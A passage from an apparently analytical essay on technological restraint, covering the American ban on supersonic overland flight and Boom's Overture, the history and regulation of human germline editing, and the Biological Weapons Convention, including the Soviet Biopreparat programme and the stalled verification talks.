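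Boom plans to build the Overture, an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers that would fly at Mach 1.7. InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026) reports that it has 130 orders and pre-orders from United, American and Japan Airlines. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and three other large engine manufacturers declined to take part, so Boom is developing its own engine. The company ran the core of a prototype in November 2026. *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) explains that Boom will first use the core in gas turbines for AI data centres, to earn money and prove that the core is reliable.

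Boom aimed to have the Overture ready in 2029, but United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October, "It's not going to happen in '29", according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). More than a year after Trump ordered an end to the ban, Boom still has no complete engine, which suggests that the law was not the only serious obstacle.

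Changing American law would not open routes over other countries. Canada and several European countries have their own restrictions. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets common standards, does not expect to finish a standard for quiet sonic booms until 2031, and the FAA decided not to wait for it. The FAA must also set takeoff and landing limits before new supersonic airliners can enter ordinary service, and it said in June that it would propose another rule later in the year.

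### A delay, a redirection or a bad investment?

The ban has lasted 53 years, but it has probably delayed supersonic flight over the United States by less than that. Even if the government had allowed such flights in the 1970s, the aircraft's fuel costs would probably have kept airlines from offering them. The delay should be measured from the date when someone could have built a quieter, cheaper and profitable aircraft to the date when someone does. The first date is unknown and may not have arrived yet.

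The FAA has issued only four special permits for supersonic flight, in 2003, 2010, 2024 and 2026, one of them for a spacecraft. This is a rough sign that few companies were interested in testing supersonic aircraft. The FAA estimates that an application costs about $111,000, which is trivial next to the cost of developing an aircraft, so the paperwork did not deter many serious projects. But the ban may have kept companies from starting projects at all, because a permit to test an airliner was no use without routes to fly it on.

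The evidence of redirection is better. Manufacturers and NASA are now working on ways to keep the boom off the ground, and the FAA's proposal would require them to do so. People's objection in Oklahoma City therefore still affects what engineers design, although the ban itself gave engineers little incentive to do this work for several decades.

Nixon was right that other countries would build supersonic airliners whether or not the United States did, but he was wrong about the consequences. Britain and France lost most of what they had invested in Concorde, while Boeing sold more than 1,500 of its 747s. American restraint did not stop other countries from building supersonic airliners, but the United States gave up very little by withdrawing. This was not only luck, because critics of the American programme had argued in 1971 that it would be uneconomic.

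| Heading | Civil supersonic flight | Evidence against inevitability |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Strong national prestige and hopes of 500 sales, but poor returns for investors | Weak to moderate |
| Feasibility | Two models carried passengers | Strong |
| Cause | Opposition helped end the American programme; costs did most to end Concorde | Moderate for the American programme, weak for Concorde |
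| Substitutes | Ordinary jets, which are slower but much cheaper | Weak |
| Verification | Nobody can hide a scheduled airline service or its booms | Strong |
| Duration | 53 years for the American overland ban, which the FAA now proposes to replace | Strong for the ban, uncertain for the delay it caused |
| Leakage | Britain, France and the Soviet Union built 36 aircraft, but all their services ended | Moderate |

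## Editing the human germline

Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos. A fertility laboratory can edit a human embryo without outsiders knowing, whereas nobody can hide a supersonic airliner. If an edited embryo becomes a person, that person's descendants can inherit the change. Ordinary gene therapy alters only a patient's somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction, so a mistake normally harms only the patient.

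The main editing tool is CRISPR, which scientists adapted from a bacterial defence system in 2012. It cuts DNA at a chosen point, and the cell then repairs the cut, changing the sequence there more or less as intended. American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. As Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains, gene therapies often cost millions of dollars per patient because the editing machinery has to reach the right organ. Editing a single-cell embryo in a dish might cost a few thousand dollars, according to Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded a company to pursue embryo editing.

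No worldwide treaty bans starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, although a 1997 Council of Europe convention bans it for the roughly thirty countries that have ratified it. Restraint has depended mainly on scientists' norms and national laws.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists had practised this kind of restraint decades before CRISPR. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms and growing the result in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

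In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the deferred work under precautions matched to its estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists would still not attempt the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into rules for the researchers it funded, and it relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

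The pause therefore lasted seven months, or nearly two years counting the wait for the official rules. Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed it. Nobody could have checked every laboratory, but no breach came to light. Scientists had strong reasons to break it, since the methods were already leading to Nobel prizes and the first biotechnology companies. But the pause was short, and it affected a small group of scientists who mostly knew one another and depended on a few public funders. It is good evidence that scientists can agree to a brief delay, but not that they could keep one up for decades. The organisers of Asilomar also left the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda.

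### From the 2015 summit to the first edited babies

Human genetic engineering became an urgent question in April 2015, when Chinese researchers reported using CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. In December the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded that clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society about the proposed use. They said laboratory research could continue, and chose not to call for a moratorium.

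*Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of ethics statements up to 2018, found that most opposed heritable editing for the time being. That qualification was a weak point because it left each scientist to judge when the conditions for going ahead had been met.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and used CRISPR in their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The medical case was poor, because clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. In November 2018, He announced the birth of twin girls, just before the Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing opened in Hong Kong. Several American scientists had heard about his plans, and none had alerted the public.

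A Chinese court later revealed that there was a third baby. He Jiankui spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, then about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. The court also convicted two colleagues and found that the team had forged ethics documents. China then had only guidelines against heritable editing, which *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes as less enforceable than laws, so prosecutors brought charges of practising medicine illegally. In 2021, China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in its own right. A later guideline also bars clinical research on germline editing, according to *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*.

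### The 2019 call for a moratorium

Within days of the breach, the organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned He's work and said the risks were still too great for clinical trials. But they added that it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials", according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and seventeen others, including Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, called in Nature for a global moratorium on clinical germline editing. They proposed that countries pledge to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for a couple of years, and found a good medical reason and broad agreement among its people.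 They did not want a treaty because they thought countries should keep the right to decide. The main change from 2015 was that governments, rather than individual scientists, would judge when the conditions had been met.

Jennifer Doudna, another pioneer of CRISPR, thought the call for a moratorium mostly restated what scientists had been saying for years, and preferred strict rules with a route to responsible use. David Baltimore, who chaired the 2015 summit, objected that a moratorium gives people a fixed idea of what they must not do and for how long, when the science may change quickly. Neither argued that germline editing was inevitable. Other critics pointed out that someone like He, who had ignored the existing norm, would ignore a moratorium too. That objection is fair, but the proposal was also aimed at governments, fertility clinics and investors, who have more to lose by breaking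 a public commitment.

Governments never adopted the five-year moratorium, although most already had some restrictions. In 2020 a commission of the American and British academies described what a first acceptable use might be. The organisers of a third summit, held in London in 2023, said researchers had still not shown heritable editing to be safe and effective, and public debate was unfinished.

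### National laws and the American budget rider

Before 2020, many people assumed that few countries had rules on human germline editing. For *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues checked policy documents for 106 countries, including guidelines and treaties as well as legislation. They looked separately at policies on starting a pregnancy with a modified embryo and policies on laboratory research with such embryos.

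| Policy | Starting a pregnancy | Laboratory research |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited outright | 70 countries | 19 |
| Prohibited with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Silent or unclear | 31 | 72 |

The Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* argues that because so many countries agree, "a global agreement could be within reach". The centre campaigns for tight control of reproductive technology, and two of its staff worked on the survey. Even so, the figures are strong evidence against the claim that countries are competing to permit the practice.

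They are weaker evidence that the prohibitions work. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes that many of the laws predate gene editing and that guidelines carry no penalties. In *Response to Levrier* (2021), Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn say they classified the texts without trying to predict how a court would apply them. A determined clinic could also set up in any one of the 31 countries where the rules don't address heritable editing or are unclear.

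The United States bans heritable editing through the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants to test a new treatment on people must first apply to the FDA. Since December 2015, Congress has attached a rider, an extra clause, to the agency's annual budget (Advisory Board, 2019). The rider forbids the FDA to spend money on receiving any application for a trial in which researchers would deliberately make or alter an embryo so that its DNA carries a change descendants could inherit. Such a trial therefore cannot lawfully begin.

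The rider has survived even though it lapses unless Congress renews it with each budget. In 2019 a House subcommittee chairman, Sanford Bishop, left it out of a draft, and another senior Democrat complained that it stopped the FDA from considering cases on their merits. Bishop agreed to restore it after hearing from colleagues, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). In 2025 NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* reported that some observers expected the rider to weaken because the Trump administration was enthusiastic about deregulation and fertility treatment. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House's spending bill for 2027, which passed on 4 June 2026, again includes the rider.

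Another country's decision to go ahead with germline editing would also threaten the rider. Peter Marks, while he was in charge of gene therapy at the FDA, said the United States might then have to reconsider its ban. Citeline's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances* connects this to a fear of losing American leadership in the life sciences, which is similar to Nixon's argument for a supersonic airliner. No country has yet decided to go ahead.

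### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Britain allows one narrow kind of heritable change, mitochondrial donation, but still bans others. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause fatal disease. Doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA from their fertilised egg into a donor's fertilised egg whose own nuclear DNA has been removed. The child gets healthy mitochondria from the donor and nearly all its DNA from its parents. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children, even though the procedure doesn't edit any genes.

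Parliament approved the procedure in 2015. The fertility regulator licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and must also approve each patient. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that 22 women had undergone the treatment and seven of them had given birth to eight babies, with another pregnancy under way. All eight were developing normally. Blood tests on the newborns found that between 0 and 16 per cent of their mitochondrial DNA carried the mother's mutation. Disease usually appears only at much higher levels, often around 80 per cent. The oldest children were still toddlers, so these results cannot rule out later problems.

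This is redirection in the sense that Parliament barred changes to nuclear DNA and let doctors develop a different method for a defined group of patients. It is not a case of CRISPR researchers changing course, because work on mitochondrial donation began well before CRISPR. *Legal reflections* predicted that the British law would probably lead to permission for editing nuclear DNA, but ten years after the vote in Parliament it had not.

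The American rider blocks mitochondrial donation as well as germline editing. A STAT investigation reported in November 2026 that clinics in unregulated countries now routinely sell mitochondrial donation to foreign patients, and that fertility doctors have long promoted it for purposes not supported by good evidence.

### New companies and a new call to wait

In May 2025 three organisations that represent developers of gene and cell therapies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. They wanted stronger laws, and they also wanted to deny rogue researchers money, academic credit and equipment, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has "no legal force". The organisations had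 a commercial reason to make it. Their members sell somatic treatments, and they warned that a premature attempt at germline editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. An industry may be more willing to restrain a technology when a scandal would hurt its existing products.

Several companies were nonetheless pursuing germline editing. Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, launched the Manhattan Project, later Manhattan Genomics, in 2025. It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started Origin Genomics, which has promised to work only in the United States and under ethical supervision. She has suggested using state "Right to Try" laws to get around the federal ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Those laws give seriously ill patients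 access to unapproved treatments, and it is unclear whether a court would extend them to embryos.

Another company, Preventive, was reportedly considering work in the United Arab Emirates. According to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*, Preventive denied this and said it was doing only preclinical research. A third, Bootstrap Bio, advertises an interest in intelligence. According to Stein's *The quest to create genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025), He Jiankui has gone "from repentant to defiant" since leaving prison and has vowed to return to work on edited babies.

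The science also advanced in 2026, when a team at Columbia University reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, on one-cell human embryos that it did not intend to implant. The results were mixed, according to Scientific American. The embryos had no large deletions or missing chromosomes, but they survived only when the researchers delivered the editor as a protein, and in most of them the edits differed from cell to cell. The researchers called clinical use premature.

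Alexis Komor, a gene-editing scientist, said of the Columbia work that "the cat's out of the bag" and that it may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American academics. If there was such an agreement, it had not stopped researchers in Oregon, who edited embryos with private money some years earlier, as the Congressional Research Service noted at the time. The 2015 summit had also said that laboratory research of this kind could continue. The Columbia experiment therefore brings clinical use closer without breaking the rule against it.

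The biologist Paul Knoepfler responded with another call for a temporary moratorium. In August, Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, repeated the case for waiting at least ten years. American law had not changed by late September, when Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, described Origin Genomics' efforts to show that the benefits of its method outweigh the risks. Some critics read South Africa's 2024 research guidelines as a step toward allowing heritable editing, and a national dialogue there that autumn discussed whether the country should ever allow it.

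### Did one defector prove the ban futile?

He Jiankui showed that norms and guidelines could not prevent the first birth of a gene-edited baby. Only one of the many scientists with the necessary skills had to disagree with the rest for it to happen, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

Most of the feared harms, though, depend on widespread use. Three edited children have almost no effect on the human gene pool and do not pressure other parents to edit their own. Whether the rules have prevented these harms depends on how many more children would have been edited without the rules. Since He's announcement, nobody has publicly and credibly reported another birth, although editing tools have become more accurate. The rules and his punishment may have deterred people, but there could also be no reported births because hardly anyone wanted the procedure or because it did not work well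 enough to sell.

Medical demand for germline editing is small. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene that causes disease only when a child inherits it from both parents, each embryo has a one in four chance of being affected, so the chance that three embryos are all affected is 1 in 64. Screening is useless only for the rare couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease, such as two parents with sickle cell disease. According to a 2019 estimate cited in Undark and based on 19 disorders, fewer than a dozen American births a year could involve such couples. Over the eight years since 2018, that comes to fewer than 100 births, even if every couple had chosen editing.

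Demand for germline editing could grow. There may be thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa whose children would all have sickle cell disease. Better somatic treatments may also add to the number, because they let more people with genetic diseases grow up and have children but don't remove the mutation they pass on, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* describes. However, Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded the company Nucleostream, told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that germline modification is "only for enhancement". Many parents might pay for a more intelligent child, but intelligence depends on many genes and on upbringing, and nobody knows how to edit for it reliably.

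Technical risk is a further obstacle even for simple diseases. An editor often changes some of an embryo's cells and misses others, a result biologists call mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. Suppose an embryo has 100 cells and the editor has damaged 10 of them at random. A test of five cells would miss the damage about 58 per cent of the time, and the clinic might then implant the embryo.

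Opinions differ on how soon this will change. Berry thought a well-funded team working abroad could implant edited embryos within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, expected the technology to be ready in three to five years. The gene therapy organisations said it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks fully. These forecasts are partly about different things, because a clinic could produce a baby long before anyone knew whether the method was safe, as He Jiankui did in 2018.

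Comparing embryo editing with mitochondrial donation helps to separate, roughly, the effect of the rules from weak demand. Like embryo editing, mitochondrial donation has few patients with a clear medical need, and the United States bans it. Clinics abroad have still sold it, but they have not openly sold embryo editing. So a small medical market does not by itself explain why nobody sells embryo editing. The comparison is imperfect because mitochondrial donation avoids the risk of miscut DNA, which must account for some of the difference. The rest probably comes from stigma and fear of prosecution.

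The companies' behaviour suggests that the rules matter too. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to change the American rider, which would have been pointless if the rider had no effect. Patents add a less visible restriction. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the more precise editing methods, told Undark that its written licences forbid any use for human germline modification.

A clinic might, however, be able to keep such births secret. The public learned about He's babies because he wanted credit for them, and a wealthy couple who paid for an edited child would have good reason to say nothing. More than three edited children may have been born. But secrecy limits how far the practice can spread, because a company that wants thousands of customers has to advertise.

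The rules have probably delayed commercial attempts, but technical risk and weak medical demand have done at least as much to keep germline editing rare. Those obstacles will shrink if researchers solve mosaicism or learn to alter traits that many parents want, and the laws will then be tested much more severely than they have been so far.

| Heading | Heritable genome editing | Evidence against inevitability |
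|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Fame for the first scientist, few medical patients, and perhaps a large market for enhancement later | Weak to moderate |
| Feasibility | Three known births, but no reliable way to check an edited embryo | Weak to moderate |
| Cause | Laws and stigma, together with technical risk and weak demand | Moderate |
| Substitutes | Embryo screening for most couples; donor eggs or sperm and adoption for the rest | Weak |
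| Verification | A clinic can hide a pregnancy, but not a large business | Weak for single births, moderate for widespread use |
| Duration | Eleven years since the 2015 summit, with one known defector | Moderate |
| Leakage | One Chinese team; later companies have discussed moving abroad, with no reported births | Fairly strong so far |

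## Biological weapons

Biological weapons spread bacteria, viruses or toxins to kill or sicken people, livestock or crops. A government can hide a laboratory that makes them about as easily as a clinic can hide an edited embryo, and military rivalry gives the government a stronger motive than the clinic has. The United States gave up a working arsenal in 1969, and most of the world later agreed to a ban. The Soviet Union joined the ban and broke it on an enormous scale. Some people cite this as evidence that military rivals cannot restrain themselves. Others reply that hardly any government has used these weapons since 1945.

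### Why Nixon ended the American programme

The US Army opened its main germ-warfare laboratory at Camp Detrick, Maryland, in 1943, fearing that Germany and Japan had biological weapons. Germany had done little work on them, but the Japanese army's Unit 731 had spread plague in Chinese cities. After the war, American officials shielded the unit's scientists from prosecution in exchange for their data. By the 1960s the US Army had a production plant in Arkansas and could make several agents in quantity, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia. In trials over the Pacific, aircraft sprayed live agents upwind of vessels carrying caged monkeys, and the agents infected animals many miles away.

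On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would "renounce the use of any form of deadly biological weapons" and limit itself to defensive research. He extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970, and the army destroyed its stockpile over the next three years. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, he ended the programme just as it was succeeding after 25 years of work.

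Nixon's officials doubted that biological weapons would be much use in a war. An attack depends on the wind, sunlight kills many of the organisms, and victims do not fall ill for days, so a general could not rely on them to win a battle. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em," Nixon told the speechwriter William Safire, as Safire recalled it.

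Officials also worried that poorer countries would copy the American programme. Nuclear weapons were so expensive that few countries could build them, which suited the United States. If the programme showed that germs could kill on the same scale for far less money, it would help weaker countries threaten the United States. Domestic politics mattered too, because Nixon was under attack over the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and an army nerve-gas test had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of biological weapons, but Nixon overruled them.

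In the two-player game described earlier, Nixon thought restraint was the better choice even if the Soviet Union raced. He therefore didn't need to trust the Soviets or inspect them, and he acted before any treaty existed. His decision is good evidence that a great power will give up a weapon that works, but weak evidence that it will give up one it thinks it needs.

### What the 1972 convention bans and leaves out

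Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons too, but it dropped that demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the United Nations disarmament office, describes the convention as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

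Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up any equipment designed to deliver such agents in war. The article does not mention using the weapons. The Geneva Protocol had already banned their use in war in 1925, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs treats the convention as effectively banning their use as well.

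Whether the convention permits an agent therefore depends on its purpose. The convention does not ban any particular germ or set a maximum amount. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, so an outsider who finds anthrax there cannot tell from that alone whether the laboratory is breaking the law. Permitted work can also be dangerous. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

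The convention's largest omission is verification. It has no inspectors and no agency to employ them. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. The American government doubted that anyone could verify the ban, but it had already given up its own weapons and had little to lose by signing. Since 1986 members have agreed to submit annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, biodefence research and past weapons programmes. Many members do not submit them, and nobody checks the reports that are submitted.

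### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk release

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s, while it was negotiating and signing the convention, its leaders decided to expand and modernise the programme. In 1974 they founded Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. It did make these products, which gave its scientists an innocent explanation for buying fermenters and growing dangerous germs. The Ministry of Defence also kept its own laboratories.

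Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy head before he moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. He said one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could make 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in about seven months if war came. He also said the military kept tonnes of smallpox virus after the disease had been eradicated. Some specialists think Alibek exaggerated, but other former Soviet scientists and later Western visitors to the sites confirmed that the programme was vast. No other country is known to have run one nearly as large.

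On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. According to Alibek, workers had removed an air filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. People downwind began to die within days. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized hospital records.

American officials voiced suspicions in 1980, but the meat story was hard to disprove from abroad. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to give up germ weapons, found the story plausible for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples from the victims, which showed that they had breathed in the spores. The team then asked relatives and survivors where each victim had been on 2 April.

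*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) reported that most victims had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres downwind from the laboratory. Sheep and cows had died along the same line as far as 50 kilometres away. The paper identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died, and estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores. Some victims did not fall ill until six weeks after the release. The accident therefore showed that the weapon was deadly but poorly suited to an army that needed quick results.

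Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about Pasechnik's account, and British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths, and he ordered an end to offensive work. By then the Soviet Union, and briefly Russia, had been breaking the convention for 17 years.

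### Did the treaty make the Soviet programme bigger?

Some critics think the convention backfired. The order of events supports them. Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, the two superpowers signed the convention in 1972, and the Soviet Union founded Biopreparat in 1974. Soviet leaders may have seen a chance to be the only power with a modern germ arsenal, or they may have expanded their program because they thought the Americans were cheating. Alibek wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement."

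The American government may have encouraged that disbelief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American intelligence used double agents to convince Moscow that the United States was still secretly developing biological weapons. If Soviet leaders believed this, the deception was partly to blame, and a treaty with inspections might have corrected their mistake.

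Other historians give more weight to causes inside the Soviet Union. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), emphasise the influence of Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. He told the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapons and that Soviet biology had fallen behind. Military money would also help it catch up. At the time, Paul Berg and his colleagues were asking scientists to defer some work on recombinant DNA, so the Soviet leaders had a reason to invest with or without a treaty.

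The available archives do not settle the dispute. The best collection belonged to Vitaly Katayev, an official on the Communist Party's Central Committee, and is now at Stanford University. The journalist David Hoffman drew on it for *The Dead Hand* (2009). The papers show that senior leaders knew about the programme in the 1980s and discussed how to hide it from foreign inspectors. In May 1990, the Politburo member Lev Zaikov described the programme to Gorbachev in a memorandum. But the papers come mostly from the programme's last years, and historians have not seen the records that would show why the Politburo chose to expand the programme in the early 1970s.

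The convention did not create the Soviet programme, which was already more than forty years old. It may have made the programme larger, though nobody has proved this. It very probably made the programme more secretive, because the Soviet Union had to hide the work behind a civilian organisation. For the convention to have backfired overall, the added danger from the Soviet programme would have to outweigh the danger from all the programmes that other countries would otherwise have started or continued. Nobody has a good estimate of how many such programmes there would have been.

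### Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo

Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it when it restarted its biological weapons programme in the mid-1980s. By the Gulf War of 1991 it had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin or aflatoxin. The ceasefire terms gave UN inspectors far greater powers than any arms control treaty, but they still needed four years to get an admission. They noticed that Iraq had imported tonnes more of the material used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could have needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents, and the next month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted that it had put them into weapons.

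Inspectors also find it hard to prove that a country has no biological weapons. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it believed that Iraq still had such weapons and mobile laboratories to make them, but it found neither.

South Africa was a full member of the convention when its apartheid government began Project Coast in 1981. Its scientists put anthrax in cigarettes and botulinum toxin in drinks, apparently to kill individual opponents, but they do not seem to have built battlefield weapons. The public learned most of the details in 1998 from the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. The small programme had broken the treaty for years without other members exposing it.

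Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon. It tried to spread botulinum toxin from 1990 and sprayed anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo building in 1993. Neighbours complained of the smell, but nobody is known to have died. The anthrax resembled a nearly harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine. In March 1995 the cult killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent. Its failure with biological weapons shows how much practical skill an attack required in the 1990s, but not that attacks will always require as much.

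### Why the convention still has no inspectors

After the Soviet and Iraqi programmes became known, members tried to add a verification system. They began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had a full draft of about 200 pages. The draft would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept routine visits, and allow investigations when another member suspected a violation.

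The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials said that inspections would miss cheats but expose biodefence secrets and drug companies' trade secrets. This combined an inevitability argument with a jeopardy argument. That September, The New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant for producing bacteria, both for defensive research. Inspectors would have had to judge whether such work was really defensive.

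Some hypothetical figures show why the two sides disagreed about inspections. Suppose inspectors visit 5,000 lawful sites and five unlawful ones. If they spot half of the unlawful sites but wrongly suspect 2 per cent of the lawful ones, they raise about 100 false alarms for every two or three real violations, which supports the American objection. But suppose one country is running a programme at 20 sites, and each visit has a one in five chance of exposing it. The chance that all 20 sites pass is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. The real chance would be higher, because a government can prepare the same cover story for every site. Still, inspections are much more likely to expose a programme the size of Biopreparat than a single hidden laboratory.

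Members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), the group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the group decides by consensus and that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. In August 2026 the United States also questioned wording about "legally binding" verification. Members also disagree about trade. Some want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports, a dispute that Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes as deeply contested.

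By the end of the August session, delegates had at least informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). None of it is binding until they agree on the whole. They have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before the group's mandate expires. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even an agreement would not bring inspections soon, because the main new bodies in the draft would deal with scientific advice and international cooperation, and the section on verification mostly sets out what members should discuss next. A review conference in 2027 will consider the results.

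### Members and accusations

UNODA counts 189 members of the Biological Weapons Convention. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190, including Comoros and Kiribati, which joined in 2025. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Cost hardly explains why they haven't joined, since UNODA estimates that Chad's share would be $64 and Israel's $11,922.

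Several members may be cheating. In April 2025 the US State Department assessed that North Korea has "a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). In the same report, the department raised concerns about Russia, Iran and China (The Washington Times, 2025). Since at least 2005, American officials have accused Russia of keeping an offensive programme (Arms Control Today, 2005). They have some reason for suspicion, because Russia never opened its main military laboratories to the British and American visits that Yeltsin agreed to in 1992.

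Accusations can also be wrong. The State Department said in 2003 that Cuba had at least a limited offensive research effort. By 2010 it had no evidence of prohibited work there, and its 2024 report did not mention a problem, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

In 2022 Russia used the convention's complaint procedure to accuse the United States of supporting weapons work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposed Security Council resolution, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and ten members abstained. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* cites a June 2026 American intelligence release that described more than 120 American-funded laboratories abroad, over 40 of them in Ukraine. The United States has openly paid for decades to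 make laboratories in former Soviet countries safer, so this funding is not evidence of weapons work. But the convention gives neither side an accepted way to prove its case.

### Why have governments hardly ever used them?

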